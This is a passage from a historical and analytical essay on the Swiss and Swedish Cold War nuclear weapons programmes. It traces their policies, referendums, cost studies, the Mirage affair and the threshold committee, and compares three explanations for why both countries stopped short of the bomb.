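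Some officers had ambitious ideas about how to use the weapons. At a meeting of the national defence commission in November 1957, Etienne Primault, the head of the air force, imagined an aircraft such as the French Mirage carrying atomic bombs as far as Moscow. He reasoned that the enemy would then know bombs could fall on its own country as well as on troops crossing the Rhine. Montmollin thought that in some cases the army would have to use nuclear weapons inside Switzerland, even if this caused considerable harm to civilians.

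The government might have kept all this secret for longer if no opposition had formed. In May 1958 a group including several Social Democrats and the theologian Karl Barth began a campaign to ban nuclear weapons from Switzerland. The government prohibited an international meeting planned for 5 July in Basel, which Barth and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell were due to attend. Markus Feldmann, the justice minister, then insisted that the government announce a clear position. He wanted to be able to ask opponents of the bomb whether they were for national defence or against it.

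The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, published its declaration on 11 July 1958, before it had discussed the commission's report. The Council held that the army must have the most effective weapons to preserve the country's independence and protect its neutrality, and added: "This includes nuclear weapons." The defence ministry was to continue its studies and submit proposals at a suitable time.

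According to Swissvotes, a University of Bern project on the history of Swiss referendums, many people took this for a decision to build or buy the bomb. The *New York Times* reported the next day that the Swiss would seek atomic weapons, and the Soviet news agency TASS accused Switzerland of compromising its neutrality. The government replied that it intended to equip the army with nuclear weapons but had made no final decision to acquire any. Cerutti concludes that ministers had neither noticed how ambiguous their text was nor considered its effect abroad.

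A secret decree of 23 December 1958 was more cautious. It instructed the defence ministry to study the effects of nuclear weapons and the possibilities of buying or making them, and to intensify the search for Swiss uranium. Any enquiries abroad had to respect neutrality and involve the foreign ministry. The defence ministry did not act on the decree in 1959. After France tested its first bomb in February 1960, Chaudet proposed asking the nuclear powers about buying weapons, and France and Sweden about sharing in their tests or research. The foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, objected that Switzerland would expose itself to ridicule. The Federal Council refused the proposal and ruled that any future enquiry abroad would need a new decision by the whole government.

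### Two referendums

Swiss citizens can propose a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures, and the government must then put it to a national vote. Opponents of the bomb did this twice. Only men could vote in national referendums at the time.

The first proposal, which the anti-nuclear movement submitted in April 1959, would have prohibited the manufacture, import, transit, storage and use of all nuclear weapons. The government opposed it, but its arguments were much milder than its 1958 declaration. In a parliamentary debate that Swissvotes reproduces, the speaker reported that the Federal Council did not want to introduce nuclear weapons and was ready to support disarmament and their abolition. It only wanted to keep the question open until Switzerland could acquire them without damaging its sovereignty or neutrality, which it said was not yet possible.

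On 1 April 1962 about 65 per cent of voters rejected the ban, by 537,138 to 286,895. Only Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Ticino accepted it.

The Social Democrats were divided over a ban and had submitted their own milder proposal in July 1959, which would have required a popular vote before the army could acquire nuclear weapons. The government objected that citizens might decide wrongly out of ignorance if officials kept the technical details secret, but that publishing them could lead a foreign supplier to refuse delivery or show an enemy how to counter the weapons. On 26 May 1963 voters rejected this proposal too, by 451,238 to 274,061, or 62 per cent. The four cantons that had supported the ban also supported this proposal, as did Basel-Stadt.

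Zogg places both votes after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the first came six months before it. The Berlin Wall, which East Germany began building in August 1961, is more likely to have influenced the first vote's result.

Someone who wanted to leave the choice to the government, or to keep the option as a bargaining chip, had good reason to vote no both times, so neither result was a vote for the bomb. The results still encouraged the general staff and made it hard for the government to give up an option that voters had just refused to remove. Swiss opponents had twice forced an early decision and lost, whereas in Sweden the public argument gradually turned people against the bomb.

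### What a Swiss bomb would have cost

On 4 April 1963, before the second vote, the general staff asked three physicists, Paul Schmid, Walter Winkler and Urs Hochstrasser, to find out whether Switzerland could make nuclear weapons itself. Hochstrasser was by then the government's delegate for nuclear energy. The three worked as volunteers, on top of their normal jobs, and delivered a 58-page report on 15 November.

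The physicists considered both routes to fissile material. A programme based on highly enriched uranium would cost about 720 million francs over 35 years, an average of about 21 million a year. One based on plutonium would cost 2,100 million over 27 years, an average of about 78 million a year. Spending would be much higher while the plants were being built, though probably below 200 million in any one year. The physicists thought Switzerland could probably afford this.

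Sweden's FOA had found plutonium cheaper than enriched uranium, perhaps because it had costed enrichment methods other than the centrifuges that interested the Swiss planners. The figure of 720 million depended on centrifuges, which Switzerland did not have. Nobody there had yet shown that they would work, and in 1964 the general staff was still asking for money to study them.

The physicists also pointed out that Switzerland had too few specialists and, unlike Sweden, no empty territory or coast where it could test a weapon. Money could not quickly remove either obstacle. In April 1964 Eugen Studer, the head of planning in the general staff, signed a five-page paper proposing test explosions in underground caverns, in a region where the army could seal off everything within two or three kilometres.

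The planners' first goal was 50 aircraft bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons, each at least four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Jakob Annasohn, who had succeeded Montmollin as chief of the general staff, told ministers that this size suited the Mirage, which Switzerland had just ordered. He personally thought 50 bombs too few to justify the investment. The journalist Capella reports in *Swiss planned A-bomb* (1995), citing declassified papers, that the chief of staff recommended more than 500 warheads in 1963. One option included 30 one-megaton bombs for retaliation against "demographic" targets, meaning cities.

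Switzerland was discussing an arsenal five times as large as the one Sweden planned, although it had no weapons-grade material and only three volunteer physicists. The officers could be ambitious because nobody had yet made them choose between warheads and other equipment, so the larger figure does not prove how serious the programme was.

Ministers discussed the physicists' report on 28 November 1963. Annasohn told them that a Swiss bomb looked technically possible but certainly did not fit the current financial plans. He wanted three more years of studies, costing about 20 million francs. Willy Spühler, the Social Democratic minister for transport and energy, called a strategic deterrent nonsense because it might attract the nuclear attack it was meant to prevent. He said he would vote no if the government had to decide that day. The meeting ended without a decision.

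In August, over Chaudet's strong objections, the government had agreed to join the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It announced at the same time that Switzerland remained free to decide about nuclear weapons. The treaty permitted underground tests, so tests in Studer's caverns would have been legal.

### The Mirage affair

In 1961 parliament approved 871 million francs for 100 Mirage III S fighters from France. On 28 February 1964 Chaudet had to tell his colleagues that the aircraft would cost far more (Modoux 2014, *Du Mirage au Gripen*). The design had changed constantly, according to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Der Mirage-Skandal*. On 24 April the government asked parliament for another 576 million francs, an increase of two-thirds. This was the largest supplementary credit a Swiss government had ever requested (Swiss Parliament 1964).

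Members of parliament felt that the government had duped them. Both chambers ordered an inquiry under Kurt Furgler, the first of its kind in the modern federal state. On 1 September the investigators concluded that "Parliament was indeed misled". Parliament cut the order from 100 aircraft to 57 and demanded a reorganisation of the defence ministry, including a new chief of armaments and stricter cost controls.

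The scandal removed the leading advocates of a Swiss bomb. Primault had to resign, and Annasohn left at the end of 1964. Chaudet, much weakened, announced his resignation in November 1966. The general staff's estimates also became less credible, because officials who had misjudged the price of an existing aircraft now wanted parliament to believe their figures for a weapon that nobody in Switzerland had designed. The overrun alone equalled four-fifths of the projected cost of a uranium bomb programme.

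Annasohn applied for funding at a very bad time. On 24 April, the day the government requested the extra Mirage money, he asked for the 20 million francs to look for uranium, study centrifuges and investigate weapon design and testing. On 5 June the Federal Council took note of the physicists' report and told two ministries to spend about three years preparing the basis for a decision. It agreed to pay for one expert for the defence ministry's share of this work.

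Ministers made that decision three months before the inquiry reported, and some had opposed the bomb well before the scandal, so the Mirage affair cannot be the whole explanation. But the affair ended any chance that parliament would approve a large, partly secret weapons budget.

Cerutti thinks the general staff probably preferred the Mirage to the Swedish Draken because it could carry nuclear bombs better, although the minutes of the December 1960 meeting at which the government chose the Mirage do not mention nuclear weapons. Primault's remark in 1957 supports Cerutti's view. Annasohn's comment about the size of the bombs is weaker evidence, since it shows only that planners later matched the bomb's size to an aircraft they had already ordered.

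### What the planners asked for and what they got

Planning continued after 1964, and some proposals grew larger even as they became less likely to be carried out. Readers can compare the general staff's requests with the government's answers in Stussi-Lauterburg's account of the files.

| Year | Request or plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 20 million francs over three years for preparatory studies | One expert |
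| 1967 | A working group growing from 15 to 52 full-time staff over five years | Two or three people |
| 1968 | 400 warheads within 15 years, at 100–175 million francs a year | The defence minister rejected a secret coordinating committee |
| 1969 | 1.5 million francs for centrifuge development | The finance ministry refused to include it in the budget |

The 1968 plan would have cost between 1.5 and 2.6 billion francs. It included bombs for the existing fighters, and warheads for missile launchers and for a guided missile that Switzerland had not yet bought.

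Nello Celio, who succeeded Chaudet at the start of 1967, was responsible for most of these refusals. He discovered that in January 1966 the government had allowed the general staff to study uranium centrifuges and fast breeder reactors. Celio wrote to his colleagues that such studies, when run by the defence ministry, clearly pointed to a wish to develop atomic bombs. He wanted his ministry to have nothing more to do with the studies. But he also thought Switzerland should not sign the NPT without getting something in return, so he did not stop the work entirely. In July 1968 he moved to the finance ministry, which came to consistently oppose spending on nuclear weapons.

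The civilian projects were failing as well. The state had paid half the cost of an experimental heavy-water reactor in a cavern at Lucens, in western Switzerland. Its builders had chosen metallic uranium as fuel, partly for military reasons. On 21 January 1969 a fuel element exploded, partly because the metallic uranium had corroded. The explosion contaminated the cavern, and cleaning it took years, as Wildi describes in *Der Traum vom eigenen Reaktor*. The electricity companies had already lost interest, and since 1964 several had turned to light-water reactors from the United States.

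### The threshold committee

Spühler, by then foreign minister, proposed on 20 August 1968 that Switzerland sign the NPT. Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia the next day. In the outcry that followed, the government put off signing the treaty, which the Soviet Union had co-sponsored. It signed on 27 November 1969. Opponents in the upper chamber of parliament then delayed ratification until 9 March 1977.

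On 30 April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the defence ministry set up a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues, with a scientific advisory council. The committee's task was to maintain enough expertise for Switzerland to count as a threshold state, in case the treaty collapsed and West Germany, for example, acquired nuclear weapons. Its members considered this compatible with the treaty.

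The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years. From 1970 to 1972 it cost 67,949 francs in total, including the salaries of two scientists who worked for the advisory council for part of that time. This was less than one per cent of the original price of a single Mirage. Johann Jakob Vischer, the chief of the general staff in the early 1970s, said that he could not clearly see any will in the government to become a threshold power.

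After parliament's upper chamber approved ratification in 1976, the committee disbanded its scientific council. A new policy paper recommended taking every measure the treaty permitted to secure and keep threshold status. In 1979 the chief of the general staff asked for a technical study of how Switzerland could reach that status. The committee was to update the study regularly, but other projects, including protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, competed for funding. The ministry's armaments experts, whose posts existed because of the Mirage affair, steered discussion away from detonators and other practical questions of weapon design.

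The studies were good enough to attract foreign interest. In 1985 the West German military attaché, who already knew their titles and authors, asked for copies. The committee's technical secretary asked for permission to exchange some for German material, apparently forgetting that the government prohibited foreign contacts on the subject without its consent. The files do not make clear whether the exchange took place.

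At the end of that year the committee's chairman, Gérard de Loes, asked the defence minister to have the government confirm that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold state. The minister was reserved, and de Loes began to talk of closing the committee. The committee eventually voted, with one abstention, to ask to be dissolved. The defence minister, Arnold Koller, approved the request on 1 November 1988, and the committee ceased to exist on 31 December.

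### Was it a 43-year programme?

The programme lasted 43 years if counted from Frick's letter to the dissolution of the committee. The Swiss National Museum counts it this way, describing a secret nuclear weapons programme that officially shut down only in 1988, though it also calls the Swiss bomb a "paper tiger". Capella dates the end of the plans to 1964.

The earlier date is closer to the truth. From 1957 to 1964 the army had a settled aim, a government mandate and, by the end of that period, cost estimates and a first production target. Before 1957 the Swiss mostly searched for uranium and supported civilian research. After June 1964 a handful of people kept the subject under consideration, and from 1969 a part-time committee wrote studies for an emergency that it did not expect soon.

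Even between 1957 and 1964, Swiss weapons work consisted almost entirely of paper studies. Sweden's FOA had a large research staff and experimented with plutonium. Stussi-Lauterburg and Cerutti record nothing comparable in Switzerland, which had no enrichment or reprocessing plant and never came near the threshold its committee was supposed to maintain. The country's civilian reactors contributed most to a military option, since they trained specialists and might one day have yielded plutonium.

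Switzerland clearly passes two of the three tests for a cautious participant, since it professed restraint and left the decision open, but it only just passes the third, doing real work towards the weapon. The Swiss government officially wanted nuclear weapons for its army but paid for hardly any work on them. It never withdrew the declaration of 1958, so foreign observers had reason to think Switzerland closer to a bomb than it was. Sweden's public position was almost the opposite, with parliament officially ruling out the design of a bomb while FOA carried on with much of the necessary research.

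### What the public knew

The Swiss government told its citizens that it was interested in nuclear weapons, and they voted on the subject twice. They also knew about the reactors. But the government concealed the order of 1946, the commission of 1957, the decree of December 1958, the physicists' report and the numbers of warheads under discussion. Most of this became public only in the mid-1990s, when the press obtained extracts from the files. The secrecy hid both the general staff's ambitions and how little progress it had made towards them.

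Some of those involved disliked the concealment. In 1964 Schmid, one of the three physicists, complained that it went against his character to lie constantly about the purpose of the studies. Annasohn agreed and argued for openness, saying that preliminary studies did not commit the country to anything. The government did not follow his suggestion. That December Helmut Hubacher, a member of parliament, asked whether the defence ministry had a body working on nuclear armament and who its members were.

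The army's uranium was also officially secret, although in 1958 another member of parliament had told the magazine *Schweizer Illustrierte Zeitung* that Switzerland had bought ten tonnes from Belgium and kept some of it at the powder factory in Wimmis, near Bern. Officials later forgot the article and, apparently, the stock itself. The threshold committee discussed several times how Switzerland might buy and store natural uranium as a precaution, without anyone mentioning that five and a half tonnes were already in Wimmis. In 1981 the government lifted the secrecy and placed the stock under international inspection.

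## Three readings of the two programmes

The caution of Sweden and Switzerland can be read in three ways. It may have led them to give up their nuclear weapons programmes, it may have encouraged other countries to seek the bomb, or it may have made little difference because stronger countries settled the matter.

Few writers hold any of these views in pure form. Jonter attributes Sweden's retreat to public opposition, conflict between civilian and military aims, American pressure and stronger international norms. According to a review in the journal Connections of his book *The Key to Nuclear Restraint*, he thinks non-proliferation theories alone cannot fully explain such cases. The views are still worth separating because they lead to different advice. The first implies that a careful country should enter slowly and openly, the second that it should stay out, and the third that its choice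 matters much less than what the great powers do.

### Delay leads to restraint

The restraint reading rests on four premises:

1. A bomb takes many years to build, and a government can postpone the decision without making either side admit defeat.
2. In an open democracy, opponents can use those years to organise and win over the public.
3. Leaders and officers who study the weapon seriously discover costs and dangers that they had overlooked when they first wanted it.
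4. The expertise they gain earns their country a hearing in disarmament talks, which offer former supporters of the bomb another way to make the country safer.

A cautious programme in an open democracy will probably end without a bomb and leave the country better able to restrain others.

The first two premises come from one of the lessons Jonter draws from Sweden, which is that developing nuclear weapons is slow and complicated even for a country with its own nuclear industry, and that opponents have more chance to mobilise in a more open and democratic country. Erlander's change of mind illustrates the third premise. He discussed nuclear research with leading physicists, including Niels Bohr, and wrote in his memoirs that he "needed considerable years of reading, discussing and thinking" to reach a satisfactory position.

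The main source for the fourth premise is *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025), which describes disarmament diplomacy as "an exit" from the weapons plans, because both sides of the Swedish debate could support it. In 1961 Undén asked Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat, to develop a disarmament programme. The next year Sweden joined the new Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where it worked on technical solutions and argued for a ban on nuclear tests.

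Cole suggests another mechanism. Swedish leaders praised disarmament at home and abroad while the weapons research continued, and over time this helped turn the public against nuclear weapons. When the time came to build the weapons, the leaders feared the political consequences. If he is right, publicly supporting restraint can constrain a government even when it is not entirely sincere.

Delay also helps the engineers, so supporters of this reading have to explain why it should help the opponents more. One reason is that every year without a decision was another year without a bomb. But that advantage depended on peace. The CIA's *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (1961) said that Sweden might decide sooner if the international situation quickly became worse. Sweden would then have been closer to a bomb than if it had never started preparing.

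The argument also depends on what delay is compared with. It is persuasive if the alternative was an early decision to build, which Sweden might well have made if Erlander had forced a vote in 1956. But a country that refused the bomb at the outset would also have ended up without one, and sooner. Only the fourth premise gives a reason to prefer delay to early refusal, but Ireland began the United Nations diplomacy against the spread of nuclear weapons without a weapons programme. Supporters therefore need to show that Swedish expertise achieved something that a country that had refused from the start could not have achieved.

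Switzerland provides less evidence that expertise from a weapons programme later shaped disarmament policy. Peace and Health Blog's *Swiss nuclear bomb* (2010) credits Switzerland and Norway with taking the place in disarmament policy that Sweden had left vacant. But by then the last Swiss weapons committee had been closed for more than twenty years, so its expertise can hardly explain much of this.

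### Cautious programmes feed the race

On the contagion reading, a country can stop short of the bomb and still have made the world more dangerous. The premises are:

1. A weapons programme produces trained people and knowledge that a later government, or another country, can use.
2. When a peaceful democracy prepares for the bomb, the weapon looks more respectable.
3. Governments cannot be sure what other countries intend, so they respond to preparations as well as to finished weapons.
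4. Several governments are waiting to see what the others do, so one decision to build may lead to more.

A cautious programme therefore makes other countries more likely to build the bomb, even if the country that started the programme never does.

Specialists call it reactive proliferation when one state's move towards nuclear weapons prompts another's. Erlander raised this danger with his party board in 1956. Undén, who had opposed a Swedish bomb since the early 1950s, proposed a voluntary club of countries without nuclear weapons, an idea that makes sense only if one country's choice affects another's.

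American officials had similar fears. According to Jonter, they thought the risk of proliferation worldwide would increase substantially if a peaceful and democratic country such as Sweden acquired the bomb. The National Security Council, the president's main advisory body on defence and foreign policy, gave a more specific example in its 1960 *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)*. Denmark and Norway belonged to NATO but refused to have American nuclear warheads on their soil. The council thought a Swedish decision to acquire nuclear weapons might encourage them to accept the warheads.

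The CIA's 1961 estimate shows how a longer chain of reactions might work. Its analysts expected India to start a weapons programme only if China first exploded a device and became more aggressive. An Indian decision would increase the pressure in Japan to build weapons. In Sweden, that pressure would probably grow sharply if other countries had already decided to build.

One country's attitude can determine how far such a chain goes. Suppose country A will build a bomb whatever happens, B will build one once one other country has, and C will build one once two others have. All three then become nuclear states. If B would instead wait until two others had built, the chain would stop at A. On the contagion reading, a weapons programme makes a country more like the first version of B, because it has people and plant ready and can respond quickly.

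But the same readiness can make waiting safer. A government that could build a bomb in a few years has less reason to start now as a precaution than one that would need fifteen. The Swedish government argued in 1958 that the country would lose little time by waiting. Preparation may therefore make a country slower to act on mere suspicion of a rival, even if it also makes the country quicker to follow a rival that has built the bomb.

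The fears also don't establish the contagion reading's conclusion, because Erlander and the Americans were worried about a Swedish bomb, which was never built. Erlander used the danger of proliferation to argue for postponement, the policy that let the preparations continue. The contagion reading therefore depends heavily on its third premise, that other governments react to preparations. The foreign press's alarm at the Swiss declaration of 1958 gives this premise some support, but it doesn't show that another government started a programme in response.

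The premise about respectability has a similar weakness. The CIA's *Implications for the Free World and the Communist Bloc* (1959) found that many Western Europeans already accepted nuclear weapons as essential to defence and national prestige. A neutral country's programme could have strengthened that attitude but did not create it.

### The great powers settled the outcome

The great-power reading comes from realism, the school of thought that explains what states do mainly by their power and their need for security. Its premises are:

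1. A government's choice about nuclear weapons depends mainly on whether they would make the country safer at a price it can afford.
2. A small country near a superpower gains little safety from a small arsenal, which may attract an attack.
3. The great powers control much of what affects the choice, including protection, the price of nuclear fuel and the conditions on foreign technology.
4. The great powers and their main rivals respond to one another's weapons and pay little attention to those of small neutral countries.

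If so, the caution of Sweden and Switzerland explains little about why they stopped, and their programmes had little effect on anyone else.

Realists differ over details. The political scientist T. V. Paul stresses that a state outside the worst conflict zones may harm its own security if it builds a bomb and provokes other states. Cole's account of Sweden includes similar reasoning. Soviet officials warned that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders concluded that the weapons would make their country a more likely target in a war between East and West. Cole also argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear force at the same time.

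In Asterisk's *The puzzle of non-proliferation*, Robichaud describes how outside powers can change this calculation. A security guarantee, a stronger state's stated or assumed promise to defend a weaker one, reduces the benefit of having a bomb. Export controls make a bomb harder to build, and the threat of sanctions or force makes building one riskier. Jonter's other lesson from Sweden is that a country may need foreign help because the technology is so difficult, and its helpers can then press it to reconsider. The National Security Council was ready to sell Sweden modern weapons systems, but it ruled out nuclear warheads and wanted to discourage Sweden from making its own.

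American analysts also thought the great powers could keep Sweden from building a bomb by limiting their own weapons. In the State Department's *Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (1957), they judged that no Swedish government could start production if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to suspend nuclear tests. They expected Switzerland and several other small countries not to build nuclear weapons even if France or West Germany did. In 1961, the CIA suggested that such countries might hope to get nuclear weapons more cheaply from a major ally or friendly power if they ever needed them.

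This reading is weak because it can explain almost any outcome after the event. The State Department's analysts also considered Sweden's geography and budget, and concluded that Sweden would probably decide to build nuclear weapons within ten years. They thought that it could not defend itself effectively without them, that savings on the army could help to pay for them, and that the government could probably override the opposition whenever it chose. Burr's *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports* counts this among their mistaken forecasts. Cole later used Sweden's exposed position and limited budget to explain why it did not build the weapons.

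A realist can reply that the analysts misjudged Sweden's interests, or that those interests changed as American fuel became cheaper and protection seemed more likely. That may be right, but the explanation then depends on when the changes came and whether decision-makers noticed them. Robichaud is not a strict realist, since he thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more than guarantees, controls and pressure.

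Delay may also have made foreign influence more effective. Cheap fuel and hopes of protection could sway Swedish leaders partly because they had not yet committed themselves. If they had decided in 1956 to build the bomb, the same offers would have come after Sweden had spent money and staked its prestige on it.

### Where the readings disagree

The restraint and contagion readings can both be true. A programme might teach its own government to stop while frightening or encouraging others, and one would then have to weigh the two effects. Supporters of the great-power reading think that both effects were small. The three lead to different expectations:

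| | Restraint reading | Contagion reading | Great-power reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the retreat | Support falls gradually as opponents organise and leaders learn more | Interest falls when other countries hold back and revives when one builds | The retreat follows changes in prices, foreign conditions or protection |
| Behaviour of other states | Negotiators use the country's expertise, and its example helps others to stop | Governments cite the programme, speed up their own or recruit its specialists | Governments take little notice |
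| Fate of similar programmes | Slow, open programmes in democracies usually end without a bomb | Many countries stay close to a bomb, and some build when a rival does | Protected or dependent states stop, while isolated and threatened ones build |

**Why the programmes stopped.** Between 1957 and 1965, Swedish public opinion turned against nuclear weapons, American nuclear fuel became cheaper and the armed forces lost their enthusiasm. Separating these possible causes requires finding out who changed their mind, when and why. In Switzerland, voters twice refused to restrict the government's choice, yet ministers still would not pay for a serious programme. Public opposition therefore cannot be the whole explanation for both countries, though ministers may have learned from studies of what a programme would cost.

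On the contagion reading, Sweden stopped when it did partly because other countries had held back, and it might not have shown the same restraint if Germany had acquired a bomb. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) judged that Sweden's choice would probably depend largely on how far nuclear weapons spread and what this meant for Swedish neutrality. It also warned that the number of nuclear states could rise rapidly if the restraints on capable countries failed.

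American fears show what officials expected, which may differ from what happened. The contagion reading needs evidence that a government moved faster because of Sweden or Switzerland. France could be such a case, since State Department analysts thought that a move by any other country would increase the pressure on France to build nuclear weapons. But they also considered it extremely unlikely that any other country would build them first, so French influence on Sweden and Switzerland is easier to imagine than the reverse. The restraint reading needs comparable evidence that Swedish advice or example changed a treaty or another country's decision.

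Sweden and Switzerland may not be typical cases, since both were rich, stable democracies with no territory to win back. *Sweden Without the Bomb* (Cole 1994) considers how such a "status-quo" country differs from states that want to overturn the existing order, and which lessons might still apply to other countries able to build the bomb. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that dozens of states have the money and skill to build a bomb but few have done so. Since holding back is common, we can learn little from two more examples about whether caution was the cause. A fairer test would include countries that professed restraint and then built the bomb.

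## Why the two programmes stopped

Any explanation of why Sweden and Switzerland ended their nuclear weapons programmes has to fit the order of events, especially when each government stopped funding weapons work and what had already changed by then.

| Years | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | Erlander begins to doubt the bomb; parliament postpones the decision | The government declares that the army must have the most effective weapons, including nuclear ones |
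| 1960–61 | Washington secretly plans to help Sweden against a Soviet attack; Erlander tells Undén that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable | The government refuses to ask other countries about weapons; parliament approves 100 Mirage fighters |
| 1963–64 | All the main parties support the test ban treaty | Ministers discuss the physicists' report without deciding; the Mirage affair begins; the government pays for one expert |
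| 1965–66 | The armed forces ask for money to shorten the path to a bomb; the government and parliament do not provide it | Canada and France will not supply uranium without a promise of civilian use; a new defence concept barely mentions nuclear weapons |
| 1967–69 | The government cuts planned defence spending, renounces the bomb and signs the NPT | The government signs the NPT |

Both countries refused to fund their programmes well before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Swiss government turned down a serious research programme in June 1964, more than five years before it signed. The Swedish parliament voted against funding in 1966, two years before Sweden signed. The treaty therefore cannot have stopped either programme, although the test ban and the negotiations that followed may have had some influence. The Swedish defence cuts of 1967 also came too late to have caused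 Sweden's decision.

### American fuel

When the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, light-water reactors became better value than heavy-water reactors for Swedish power stations. The Americans could not forbid Sweden to keep building heavy-water reactors, because Sweden had its own uranium. But once the electricity industry lost interest in them, anyone who still wanted plutonium for weapons would have had to ask parliament for a military reactor and explain its purpose.

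The American cut in fuel prices explains much of what happened to the industrial side of the Swedish plan, but not all of it. The Marviken reactor's design problems would have caused delays whatever the Americans charged for fuel. The price cut also cannot explain Erlander's doubts, which began in 1957.

Swiss electricity companies were also turning to American reactors, and by 1966 the government thought it unfeasible to develop a purely Swiss one, as Zogg relates in his chapter in Lottaz and Iwama. This mattered less to the weapons planners there, because their cheaper option was to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which did not require a power reactor. They still needed uranium, but in 1965 Canada gave up a supply contract and France broke off negotiations, because both wanted a government declaration that the Swiss would use it only for civilian purposes. By then ministers had already declined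 to pay for more than one expert.

### American missiles

Sweden also wanted American conventional weapons. In the year to June 1959 it bought 2,000 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles for 10.2 million dollars, and that December it asked about buying or manufacturing several other types. In its 1960 policy paper, the National Security Council allowed such sales only if NATO allies had the first offer and Sweden paid for everything.

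The same paragraph instructed officials to discourage a Swedish bomb, but it did not make the sales conditional on Sweden's giving one up. Sweden still came to depend on American missile technology, which Jonter thinks gave American leaders leverage. The council also noted that a Swedish bomb built without outside help would be slow and costly and might take resources from the modernisation of existing forces. By offering good conventional weapons, the United States made it seem that Sweden would give up more by building a bomb.

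Nilsson and Wyss (2016), in *The Armed Neutrality Paradox*, compare American policy towards the two countries in the late 1940s and early 1950s. They find that diplomatic, economic and technological steps brought both into the Western security system, until parts of their armed forces were hard to separate from NATO's. Yet both countries' interest in the bomb was strongest several years later, so close ties with the West were not enough to end it.

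### What Sweden was told about American help

The best-known evidence that the United States protected Sweden is one sentence in the 1960 paper, and its drafting shows that the commitment was cautious. The draft of March 1960 told officials to be prepared to defend Sweden against Soviet aggression, if possible together with NATO countries. The council deleted this on 1 April because the State Department wanted to study the matter further. On 10 November President Eisenhower approved a replacement, under which the United States would be prepared to help Sweden if the Soviet bloc attacked it alone, "as part of a NATO or UN response to the aggression".

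The council added that this wording was a basis only for the United States' own planning, not for planning within NATO. It did not specify what kind of help Sweden would get, and the sentence does not mention nuclear weapons. The text is a contingency plan and falls well short of a security guarantee. President Kennedy rescinded the whole paper on 2 May 1962, so the policy stood for just under eighteen months, but that doesn't prove he was less willing to help Sweden.

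Jonter has found no evidence that the Americans ever told the Swedish government about it. Swedish commanders nevertheless noticed a change in American attitudes and took it to mean that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. Jonter thinks this belief made it easier for the officers, and for Conservative politicians who had wanted the bomb, to give it up.

The officers had some grounds for the belief. The council's paper called for "discreet liaison" with the Swedish military to prepare for possible cooperation later, and the United States was selling Sweden missiles. There are also hints of closer preparations. According to the historian Wilhelm Agrell, cited by Arms Control Wonk, Sweden lengthened several air force runways in the later 1960s enough for strategic bombers, which it did not have. The lawyer Ove Bring recalls that the air force fitted its tankers with NATO-standard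 nozzles. Some people infer that Sweden secretly agreed to give up the bomb in return for protection, but few primary documents exist to confirm even the cooperation.

The dates do not fit such a bargain very well. The runway work seems to have come at about the same time as the military's retreat or after it, and that retreat was incomplete. *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review* (Denney 1967), a memorandum from the State Department's intelligence bureau, reports that the Supreme Commander still held that Sweden could not have an effective defence in the 1970s without nuclear weapons. In May 1966 he asked for money to cut the time needed to build them from about seven years to four. He would have had little reason to ask if he had felt sure of American protection. The government refused, although as far as we know it had received no promise of protection.

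Belief in American protection helps to explain why so few Swedish officers and Conservatives fought for the bomb after 1965, but it explains less about the Social Democratic leaders. Swiss officers could also expect an attacker from the east to meet Western forces first. This had been true since West Germany joined NATO in 1955, however, and the Swiss general staff still wanted nuclear weapons in 1957.

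### Would a bomb have attracted an attack?

In *Power versus Prudence*, T. V. Paul argues that both countries held back because a bomb would have made them less secure. A weapon that protects one state makes others feel less secure, and they respond to it. For a small neutral country near a superpower, the response might be worse than the original danger. In a war between the blocs, a neutral without nuclear weapons could hope that both sides would leave it alone. If it had them, the Soviet Union would have a reason to destroy them at the outset, in case they were used against it. Because a few dozen bombs would be a poor match for the Soviet arsenal, they would increase the risk of attack without doing much to deter one.

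People in both governments reasoned this way at the time. Undén argued that Swedish nuclear weapons might provoke a preventive Soviet nuclear strike. By 1961 Erlander had come to a similar view, and Cole describes the bomb as "more of a war magnet than a deterrent". The Swiss ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviet Union rejected "atomic neutrality", and Spühler feared that a Swiss deterrent would draw an attack.

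The Swedish air force reportedly considered storing some nuclear weapons underground and moving the rest between its bases, so that an enemy could not be sure of destroying them all. It is doubtful that this would have worked, but it shows that the officers who supported the bomb had thought about a first strike and did not consider it a decisive objection.

Paul's argument also does not fit the timing well. Sweden and Switzerland were as close to the Soviet bloc in 1965 as in 1957, when many of their leaders wanted the bomb. Paul's defenders could reply that the threat shrank because relations between the superpowers improved after the Cuban missile crisis, but then interest should have revived when the threat grew again in August 1968. Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August, two days before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, and still ratified it after the invasion. The invasion delayed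 Switzerland's signature, but the next year the Swiss finance ministry still refused to fund centrifuges. By then the decision no longer depended on short-term changes in how threatening the Soviet Union looked.

### Did the threat change, or the Swiss idea of it?

The political scientist Ursula Jasper objects that accounts like Paul's treat threats and interests as given. She studied the Swiss government's public statements on nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1969 and about sixty publications by campaigners on both sides. She concludes that the change was in how the Swiss understood security and neutrality.

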